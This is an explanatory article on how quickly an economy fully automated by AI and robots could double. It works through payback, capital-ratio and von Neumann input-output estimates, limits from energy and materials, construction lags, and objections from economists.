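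Manufacturers first responded to the shortage by moving production lines to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside AI processors, and Micron stopped selling memory to consumers. This made the shortage worse for other buyers, because a wafer of high-bandwidth memory stores only a quarter to a third as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. By March, the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone cost Apple about $150, up from $50. AI companies can't easily switch to ordinary DRAM, because the same length of chip edge would carry data at about a twentieth of the speed or less.

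Manufacturers also looked for space they could use immediately. Micron bought a fab in Taiwan that had been making older chips, and other companies fit more production into existing sites. Manufacturers are now also buying equipment quickly, and ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise about 75% in 2026. But Dylan Patel expected no large new fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

By his account, the need for more memory was foreseeable in 2024, but prices took about a year to reflect it, and manufacturers took another three to six months to start building fabs, which take two years to complete. The wait before construction therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of a delay of more than three years. Planning chip production in advance could let an automated economy avoid that wait, but to double every year it would also have to build fabs much faster than anyone does now.

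## How fast a fully automated economy could double

To grow, an automated economy would need more chip factories and more of everything else, including mines, power stations, machine tools and roads. Researchers have estimated how quickly all of this could double. They assume AI can already do every job involved, in offices and on factory floors, and don't predict when that will be true. The roughest estimate uses only two numbers, while the most careful uses official data on about 400 industries and gives a doubling time of about a year.

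### How soon a robot pays for itself

A robot's payback time is its cost divided by the value of the work it does in a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, assumes that a humanoid costs about $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that good AI control would make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, and the payback time would be

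$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months.

Damon Binder, who doubts that chips would hold back an automated economy, calculates a doubling time of six weeks in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and does $30 worth of work an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. That comes to about $260,000 a year, enough to cover the robot's price in about six weeks.

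The gap comes almost entirely from the price of the robot. Both prices are realistic, since they are close to those of the average humanoid and UBTECH's full-size models. The assumed value of the work is much less realistic for now. In January, UBTECH claimed at most half a person's efficiency for its Walker S2. At that efficiency, a $95,000 robot would take almost nine months to pay for itself, even if its owner found suitable work for it day and night.

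It would take longer than the payback time for the number of robots to double, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, since the owner spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the economy has to build a second set of factories in that year and can't spread the cost over ten. Forethought's rule is that the factory cost per robot rises by a factor of

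(years over which owners now spread the cost) ÷ (doubling time in years).

If $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for the factory, a robot has to earn $80,000 plus $20,000 × 10 ÷ T within the doubling time, T. At $240,000 a year, this takes about 1.1 years, more than two and a half times the simple payback time.

Building quickly also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years, and Forethought estimates that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories about 50 times faster. It thinks both problems would be manageable if doubling took about two years. AI could also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price, which lowers Forethought's estimate to about a year or less.

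Valuing robots' work at today's wages is another weak point. An hour of factory work is worth $30 partly because workers are scarce, so the millionth robot's work would be worth much less than the first's. A six-week payback can also be a misleading guide to how fast the economy would double. In Binder's full model, doubling would take about ten months even if robots and computing were free, because the economy would still have to build its machine tools, buildings and power stations.

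### Capital and output in manufacturing

Another estimate starts with the factories themselves. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new factories and machines a year, this kind of capital can double in about a year. For manufacturing as a whole, the estimate is

doubling time ≈ value of the capital ÷ value added per year,

where value added is what manufacturers earn from sales minus what they spend on materials and services from other firms.

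FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts value added in American manufacturing at $2,668 billion in 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures, puts manufacturers' capital at $5,464 billion. Dividing capital by value added gives 2.05 years, and the 2023 figures give 2.02. Forethought also gets two years. However, its page mislabels both amounts as billions instead of trillions, and its summary table inverts both this ratio and the robot payback formula.

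The simple division leaves out compounding and depreciation, whose effects roughly cancel. If manufacturers reinvested their output as soon as they made it, capital would grow at 49% a year and double in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, growth would fall to 39% and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

Other omissions are more serious. Manufacturers make food and medicines as well as machines, and they depend on mines, power stations and builders whose capital is not in the total. Accounting for these facts would lengthen the estimate, but two others would shorten it. Many factories stand idle at night, and robots could run them around the clock. Chemical companies, including drug makers, also hold 27% of the capital, probably because the official figures count past research as an asset, and factories can be copied without repeating that research.

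Forethought expects better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and concludes that it would be about a year or less, though elsewhere on the same page it expects "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each gone through periods of doubling about every two years, but it would be very unusual for the whole of industry to grow that fast.

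### The von Neumann growth rate

A steelworks can't expand without cement, cranes and electricity, which come from other industries. The capital ratio leaves out these dependencies because it treats manufacturing as if it made a single product that could become anything. Input-output tables include them by recording what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

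The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest tables cover 2017. One entry, for example, gives the dollars of electricity used to smelt a dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

John von Neumann, who devised the scheme for a self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The fastest steady rate, now called the von Neumann growth rate, is the largest g for which

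x = Ax + (g + δ)Bx

has a solution with positive outputs.

- x is a list of how much each industry makes in a year.
- A is a table of the goods that production uses up. Each entry gives the amount of one good that goes into a unit of another, so Ax is the total that all the industries use up in a year.
- B is a table of equipment and buildings. Each entry gives the stock of one good that an industry must have in order to make one unit of its own product a year, so Bx is the economy's whole stock of capital.
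- δ is the share of the capital that wears out each year. Binder uses different rates for different goods, typically 10–20% for equipment and 2–4% for buildings.
- g is the growth rate, so gBx is the capital that the economy adds in a year.

If people consume nothing and the economy neither imports nor exports, everything it makes is used to make other goods, replace worn-out capital or add new capital.

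With hundreds of industries, the equation has many solutions. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that the fastest growth rate, g, comes with one mix of industries, in which every industry produces something. Growth at this rate compounds continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or about 0.69 ÷ g.

#### An economy with two industries

A simple example is an economy that makes only machines and materials. Making one machine uses up 0.4 units of materials, and making one unit of materials uses up 0.1 machines. The machine industry needs a stock of 0.6 machines to produce one machine a year, and the materials industry needs a stock of 0.9 machines to produce one unit of materials a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

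If the economy makes 100 machines a year, it needs 40 units of materials. Its total stock is

0.6 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 96 machines.

Of the 100 new machines, making the materials uses up 4, and another 9.6 replace machines that have worn out. That leaves 86.4 to add to the stock, so

g = 86.4 ÷ 96 = 0.9 a year,

and the economy doubles in 0.77 years, or about 9 months.

An economy with a different mix would grow more slowly. If it made 50 units of materials instead of 40, ten would go to waste, it would need a stock of 105 machines, and only 84.5 new machines would be left over. The growth rate would fall to 0.80. Today's economies are far from the best mix, and Binder finds that changing over would take several years.

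### Results for the United States

Binder solves the equation for 398 American industries, plus two new ones that make robots and run data centres. He adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants to the $27 trillion of capital that private companies own, because industry couldn't work without this infrastructure.

The result depends heavily on how many hours the factories run, since a machine takes the same amount of steel to build however much it is used. Binder takes most of his figures for operating hours from a Census Bureau survey of how much plants could produce under different conditions.

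| How factories run | Growth rate with free robots and compute | Growth rate at Binder's expected costs | Growth rate at ten times those costs | Doubling time at expected costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
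| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

His central case is the third row, with a growth rate of 0.788 a year and a doubling time of ten and a half months. He expects a real robot economy to fall between the third and fourth rows. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people do, but equipment would still need to cool and tools would still wear out.

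Construction and machinery would make up 37% of this economy's output, compared with 6% of American output today. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, so making robots and compute free raises the growth rate only slightly. Making them ten times more expensive has a much larger effect, cutting the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthening the doubling time to a year and a half. In his August article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A tenfold increase is not an extreme case, because his estimate of the compute needed to replace a person could be wrong by much more than that.

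Binder also ran the calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed data and assuming that labour is free and factories run as they do now. The growth rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. This method gives 0.54 for the United States, slightly below the 0.61 from the detailed tables. China is the main omission because Binder found no reliable data for it. He would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

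### Limits on raw materials and energy

An economy that doubles every year is ten times larger after three years and four months, so it would quickly use up the best mineral deposits. Binder assumes the equipment needed to mine a ton of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's grade. If the rock contains half as much copper, the mine has to process twice as much rock.

Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. By his estimate, an economy twice the size of today's would have to mine 0.37% ore, which takes 1.4 times as much equipment per ton of copper. At ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15% and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals instead of forming copper minerals, and the energy needed to extract them may rise by a factor of 100 or more. Aluminium could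 replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

Dysprosium, which is used in the magnets of many robot motors, would be harder to replace. It makes up a small part of rare-earth ore, so producing a ton would require mining and processing 50–100 tons of rare earths. Binder estimates that at ten times today's output, each ton would need seven times as much equipment. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these are far weaker.

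Even so, scarcer metals barely slow his economy, because mining is such a small part of it. Realistic increases in the cost of metals lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Iron, the metal a fast-growing economy needs most, is plentiful.

Oil is the main constraint. People have extracted about 1.57 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital would take 0.7–1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned during construction. Reaching five times today's capital would take 2.5–3.5 trillion barrels, more than the recoverable supply. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. One reader pointed out that factories can already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, and Binder agreed that the oil limit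 applies only to current methods.

The economy could instead run on nuclear or solar power. Binder models grids that rely on a single source, using official American cost projections and assuming that factories run day and night.

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
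| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

The solar figures are probably too high for a grid powered only by solar, because four hours of storage won't last the night. Binder accepted this when a reader raised it.

Solar power slows growth because panels and batteries take a lot of capital for the energy they supply. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates each industry's physical payback time, the time its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The payback time is about 19 days for steelworks and 30 days for today's power stations, but 19 months for a grid built from current solar panels. An economy that runs on such a grid can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 1.57 years, or 0.64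 a year. In the fossil-fuel version of the same model, before any allowance for delays, unlimited free energy raises growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because the economy still has to copy its machine tools and steelworks.

### Construction lags

The equation also assumes that new capital is productive immediately. In practice, there is a construction lag between committing resources to new equipment or buildings and having them in operation. A lag means more lost output in a fast-growing economy because the steel in a half-finished factory could have been used to produce more steel.

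The effect is easiest to see in an economy with only one kind of capital, K. Each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, which start working after a lag of τ years. The capital that starts work today therefore depends on how much there was τ years ago:

dK/dt = a·K(t − τ).

If the economy grows steadily, K(t) is proportional to e^(gt). Putting this into both sides gives

g·e^(gt) = a·e^(g(t − τ)),

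and dividing by e^(gt) leaves

g = a·e^(−gτ).

The growth rate g appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual way to solve it is to guess g, calculate the right-hand side and repeat with the result until g stops changing. If a is 0.8 and there is no lag, g is 0.8 and the economy doubles in about 10 months. A lag of 3 months lowers g to 0.68 and raises the doubling time to about a year. A lag of 2 years lowers g to 0.38 and raises the doubling time to 22 months.

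Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. If a doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, the growth rate doubles when there is no lag, but rises only from 0.38 to 0.54 when the lag is two years.

In the full model, Binder gives buildings and equipment separate lags. These are the growth rates for his central case:

| Lag for equipment | No lag for buildings | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
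| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The lag is only about half the construction time, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so the lag was less than three months. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could put up most buildings in three to six months.

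The third part of his series puts the growth rate at 0.68, using a separate lag for each industry and assuming that AI removes all regulatory delays and always matches the fastest real projects. He counts the time it takes to make something but not the time customers wait in line. A large transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but buyers now wait years for one. Leaving out the wait is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but it would matter a great deal while the economy was still building those factories.

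### Growth when people consume some of the output

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories stop for maintenance and in 9 months if they never stop (growth rates of 0.59 and 0.95 per year). These estimates assume doubled mining and fossil-fuel costs, a one-month lag for equipment and a six-month lag for buildings. They also assume that the economy reinvests everything, whereas Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

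To estimate how much people would choose to reinvest, Binder uses a standard economic model named after Frank Ramsey, in which

g = (g_max − ρ) ÷ η.

Here g_max is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. If η is 2 and ρ is close to zero, people reinvest half of what they could and the economy grows at half its maximum rate. Binder's chosen values lower the two growth rates to 0.32 and 0.57 per year, with doubling times of 2.2 and 1.2 years.

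He suspects that competition would lead to more reinvestment than this, because a government that feared its neighbour would find it hard to ignore a widening gap in output. Suppose that two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

### What Binder assumes

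By far the most important assumption is that AI can already do every job in mining, energy, construction and manufacturing, including repairs, at a cost no higher than Binder allows for robots and compute. It doesn't have to replace workers such as babysitters and lawyers, who don't affect how fast factories can build factories. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to matching people in general and that he had failed to automate his own job.

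He is more confident about the machinery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, so he thinks capable AI could do a lot with simple robot hands. This is a good answer to the claim that factory work requires human-like touch, but it doesn't show that the robots would last. Frequent breakdowns would raise their cost in the model.

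Binder also assumes that doubling every input always doubles output, and that dollar values are a fair substitute for physical quantities such as tons and kilowatt-hours. His capital data are even coarser than his list of 398 industries, because official statistics give the ratio of capital to output for only about 70 broad groups. This coarseness adds to the doubt about whether the model would reveal a bottleneck in advanced chipmaking.

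The model describes what would be possible under these conditions. One reader, reposting Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because input-output tables don't show when AI will be able to repair a rolling mill.

### Production methods for an economy without workers

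Binder's main calculation keeps the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy where labour is expensive and people have to be present. The third part of his series considers how an automated economy might change them without inventing anything new:

- Companies could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.
- AI could run average factories more like the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap.
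- Manufacturers could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's last 20 years hardly matter.
- Industries could use more labour and less equipment, because robots and compute would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage.

With all four changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 a year and the economy doubles in six and a half months.

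Binder also looked at older production methods, using American input-output tables that go back to 1947. If labour is free, the 1947 economy could have grown more than twice as fast as the 2017 economy. Companies have since replaced workers with machinery, which saves wages but leaves more machinery to copy. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment makes little sense at today's wages, but it could be the better choice if robots did the work.

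He therefore included methods from five different years as options in the model for 97 goods that have changed little enough to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. Combining this with the first three changes in the list gives growth rates of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. Overall, he estimates a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

This range is less certain than the one-year estimate. Removing offices is the safest change, but the figure for cheap labour comes from studies of small changes in wages, which may be a poor guide to a fall of 92%. Binder based the limits on how cheaply each kind of equipment could be built on estimates by Anthropic's AI model Claude, not on measurements. He also hasn't recalculated how quickly the revised economy would run short of raw materials, or how much it would slow down if it stopped burning fossil fuels.

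## Getting from today's economy to one that copies itself

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries and enough robots to run them. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services and has very few capable robots. The first automated factories would have to buy nearly all their machines from conventional factories, so total output might barely change for several years, even if the automated part doubled every year.

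### How the automated sector builds up

Let K be the value of all automated capital, meaning robots and the factories, mines and power stations that they run without people. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, which adds gK a year, where g is the von Neumann growth rate. Investors also give it a share, s, of the ordinary economy's yearly output, Y. Together,

dK/dt = gK + sY.

If K starts at zero and Y stays constant, the solution is

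K(t) = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Suppose Y is $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, s is 2% and g is 0.7 a year. Investors then contribute $0.6 trillion a year, and after five years

K = (0.6 ÷ 0.7) × (e^3.5 − 1) ≈ $27.5 trillion.

| After | Investors have paid in | Automated capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.6 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2 years | $1.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
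| 3 years | $1.8 trillion | $6.1 trillion |
| 4 years | $2.4 trillion | $13.2 trillion |
| 5 years | $3.0 trillion | $27.5 trillion |

In the first year, most of the automated sector's growth comes from investors. By the fifth year, the sector builds nearly all of its own new capital.

Total output doubles once the automated sector can produce as much as the ordinary economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires $3 of capital, the sector needs $90 trillion of capital, which it reaches after 6.7 years.

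The growth rate affects this wait much more than the amount invested does. Cutting investment to a tenth delays reaching any given level of automated capital by at most ln 10 ÷ 0.7, or 3.3 years. In a similar calculation for the United States, Binder found that total output would double in about five years if everything the country now invests in physical capital, about 13% of GDP, went to the automated sector. If 0.1% of GDP went there instead, doubling would take about twelve years.

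### Which industries grow first

The equation assumes that investors can always buy the machines they want, but toolmakers can fill only so many orders. Binder therefore built a more detailed model with 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its installed equipment allows. In the model, a planner chooses which industries to expand, while consumption and foreign trade stay as they are now.

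The planner's final goal hardly affects what the economy should build first. According to the turnpike theorem, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first build up the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to shoes near the end.

Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow most slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations take a lot of capital. Since all production needs energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

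| How the economy runs | Years until utilities double | Years to 4 times today's output | Years to 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and compute, factories run as they do now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and compute at expected costs, factories run as they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Expected costs, factories run day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction lags. With a half-year lag and up to half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years instead of the 2.4 in the last row, and the second takes another 2.3. This is close to the summary in Binder's August article, where electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two. With a one-year lag and only 30% reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth further, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

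Binder's robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run day and night. Companies will probably ship 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids in 2026, and at that rate building 20 million would take more than 300 years. As a check, he cites an Epoch AI study of humanoid suppliers, which found that production of 5–15 million a year by 2030 was plausible if demand surged. Growing from 50,000 to even 5 million a year in four years would require production to double about every seven months. That would be unusually fast, since the same study found doubling times of 10–16 months for established kinds of robot.

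Forethought expects companies to convert existing equipment to make robots, so they wouldn't have to build every factory from scratch. Binder tested the idea by letting his planner dismantle buildings and machines and reuse the parts. Even when nothing was lost in dismantling, this saved a few months at most, because most capital is either housing or already making things people need. A converted car plant could still give robot makers a quick start, but there are no spare power stations to convert.

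Binder expects the early years to feel like an investment boom. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories.

His timings start from the day AI can do every job and assume that robot crews already know how to build quickly and that the planner makes no mistakes. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity and learn how to use it. But companies would probably have automated a good deal by then, which would give the build-up a head start.

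### AI directing human workers

AI could raise factory output before there are many capable robots. In the first stage of Forethought's account, AI directs human workers, which requires better software but no new machines. Workers would carry phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them as they worked. It would also use the recordings to improve whole production processes and to coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates the gain in physical output as

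2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which it rounds down to about 10.

The factor of 2 for better workers is at the top of the measured range. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, would produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9. A factor of 2 therefore means that advice from a phone makes the average worker better than almost anyone doing the job today. Forethought rounds up because AI might find methods that even the best workers don't use, but advice can't quickly replace strength or years of practice.

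For firms, Forethought relies on studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Some of those firms probably do well because they have better workers or newer equipment, so this factor partly double-counts the one for workers. Binder is far more cautious about management, and his assumption about how much AI could improve average plants amounts to a gain of only about 17%.

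The last factor assumes that office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work and double its workforce. Output would double only if the new workers also had machines. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard formula in which output is proportional to labour^0.7 × capital^0.3, so twice as many workers with the same equipment would produce 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as much. Output could rise by more than that if the new workers took night shifts, since many factories now stand idle at night.

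Multiplying the lower figures gives 1.2 × 1.7 × 1.6, or about 3.3. With Binder's figure for management, the result is just over 2. A twofold or threefold gain is therefore much better supported than a tenfold one.

Even a threefold gain would speed up the build-up of robots. If the ordinary economy could put three times as much into automated capital, accumulating the $90 trillion in the earlier example would take 5.1 years instead of 6.7. The gain would also depend on people agreeing to work under constant monitoring, and Forethought acknowledges that producing the extra output might make them less free.

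### Objections to full automation arriving

#### Tasks that only people can do

A few tasks that machines can't do might hold back all the others. Economists call these tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes an example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that people still have to decide what the computer should calculate. He expects growth to speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

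Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put this into a model. Its central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

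(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

If machines take over all the cognitive work that people do, which is about a third of all tasks, output rises by less than a fifth. If they take over 95% of all tasks, output rises 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

Binder replies that people whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula that allows for workers changing tasks. If f is the fraction of tasks that machines can't do, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)). The table compares the two formulas for f = 5%.

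| σ | Gain if workers stay in their old tasks | Gain if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's 20-fold gain is the most conservative figure in the last column, but that column assumes that people start out doing all the tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023, though they got this figure from ChatGPT's research tool and call the measurement "heroic". If they are right, people already do only 19% of tasks, and moving everyone to the last 5% would put 19 ÷ 5 = 3.8 times as many workers on them. Binder's figure holds only if he means one in 20 of the tasks that people do now. The workers would also need the right skills, and retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time.

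It also matters which tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti's examples are caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only rewiring is much like building factories. The others could hold back GDP for decades without stopping robots from making more robots.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how quickly machines improve. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, economic growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes can't be infinite, but the result does mean that nothing in their model limits growth once machines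 can do everything.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that σ matters much less once the weak links no longer involve human labour, because investment can then expand whatever is scarce. The author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast implies the 2040s or later. The author thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. The 2030 forecast depends on rapid progress on cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. UBTECH's factory robots were at most half as efficient as people in January 2026, so they would have to improve quickly.

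#### Slow adoption

Companies often take a long time to make good use of new technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists point out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

Binder answers that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether AI that can do every job will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a delay of a few years makes little difference to a forecast. He also thinks taking on AI workers would be more like hiring skilled people than like switching to cars, and notes that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did.

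The build-up equation supports his main point. Slow adoption means a low s, but investing even 0.1% of GDP is enough for output to double in about twelve years. A few determined companies could invest that much while everyone else carried on as before. How quickly people adopted chatbots is weaker evidence, because a steelworks takes years to build and a chatbot account can be opened in minutes.

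#### Regulation

Governments could refuse to allow full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways to slow it: restrict the training of large AI models, ban AI from certain kinds of work, or use copyright law to keep data away from developers. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. They expect controls on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it. Training also gets cheaper as methods improve, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance.

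Their historical example is England, which tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often took workers and machinery abroad anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned the robots today, investors would build next door, and that if the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

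England's experience shows how hard it is to keep a technology from countries that want it, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments could agree not to pursue it. Such an agreement might be easier to check than limits on software, since mines and power stations are hard to hide and only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Milder rules would mostly lengthen construction times. In Binder's calculations, the mature economy still doubles in about a year and a half with a two-year lag for buildings. The summary of Moorhouse's interview with him describes the economy doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

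### Objections to what would follow

#### Limited demand

Limited demand for goods would not slow growth until well after the build-up. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new kinds of goods that cheap production would make possible. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings.

People who lost their wages to robots would still want goods, but they could buy very little unless they owned some of the robots or received government support. Binder's population of robots doesn't need consumers, however, as long as its owners want only growth, which could continue if companies kept buying machines to make more machines and governments kept buying weapons.

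Some demand is for services performed by people, which will become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This limits how far automation can raise GDP, but not the number of factories.

#### Economists' forecasts

Many economists expect only modest growth even if AI becomes extremely capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical work. In this scenario, robots could do every task in autonomous factories as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists' median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year under this scenario, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. Their 80% range for the scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

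An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, and one growing 7% a year doubles in ten. Even the top of the economists' range is far from Binder's result.

Binder complains that economists usually avoid the question by assuming that AI will stay much as it is. This is true of some forecasts, such as one by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that Karger and colleagues cite. He expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term because it can profitably take over only a few tasks. But the complaint doesn't apply to the survey, in which economists were told what AI could do and asked what would happen next. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive.

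The survey question explains part of the gap. The scenario described what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into businesses might delay its use. Economists could therefore assume that robots capable of running a factory would go unused for years until they were approved or the factory was built. Binder's calculation starts after most of those obstacles are gone.

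Binder also counts physical output while the economists forecast GDP, but this difference matters less than it might seem. If the output of physical goods doubled in a year while everything else grew by 2%, GDP growth would be as low as 3.5% only if those goods made up about 1.5% of spending. Their share would surely be much larger during an enormous investment boom.

Some economists explained their GDP forecasts by noting that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Others pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Binder's model already includes construction times. He responds to the point about precedent by arguing that no economy has ever been able to manufacture its own workers. This is a good reason not to treat past growth as a limit, but it also means that nobody has seen an economy like the one he models.

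#### Possible or likely

A reader of Moorhouse's interview criticized Binder for saying little about how likely an industrial explosion is, and Binder doesn't answer this criticism in his replies. His argument about competition suggests that some country would probably allow full automation, but he gives no probability that AI will be able to do all the work.

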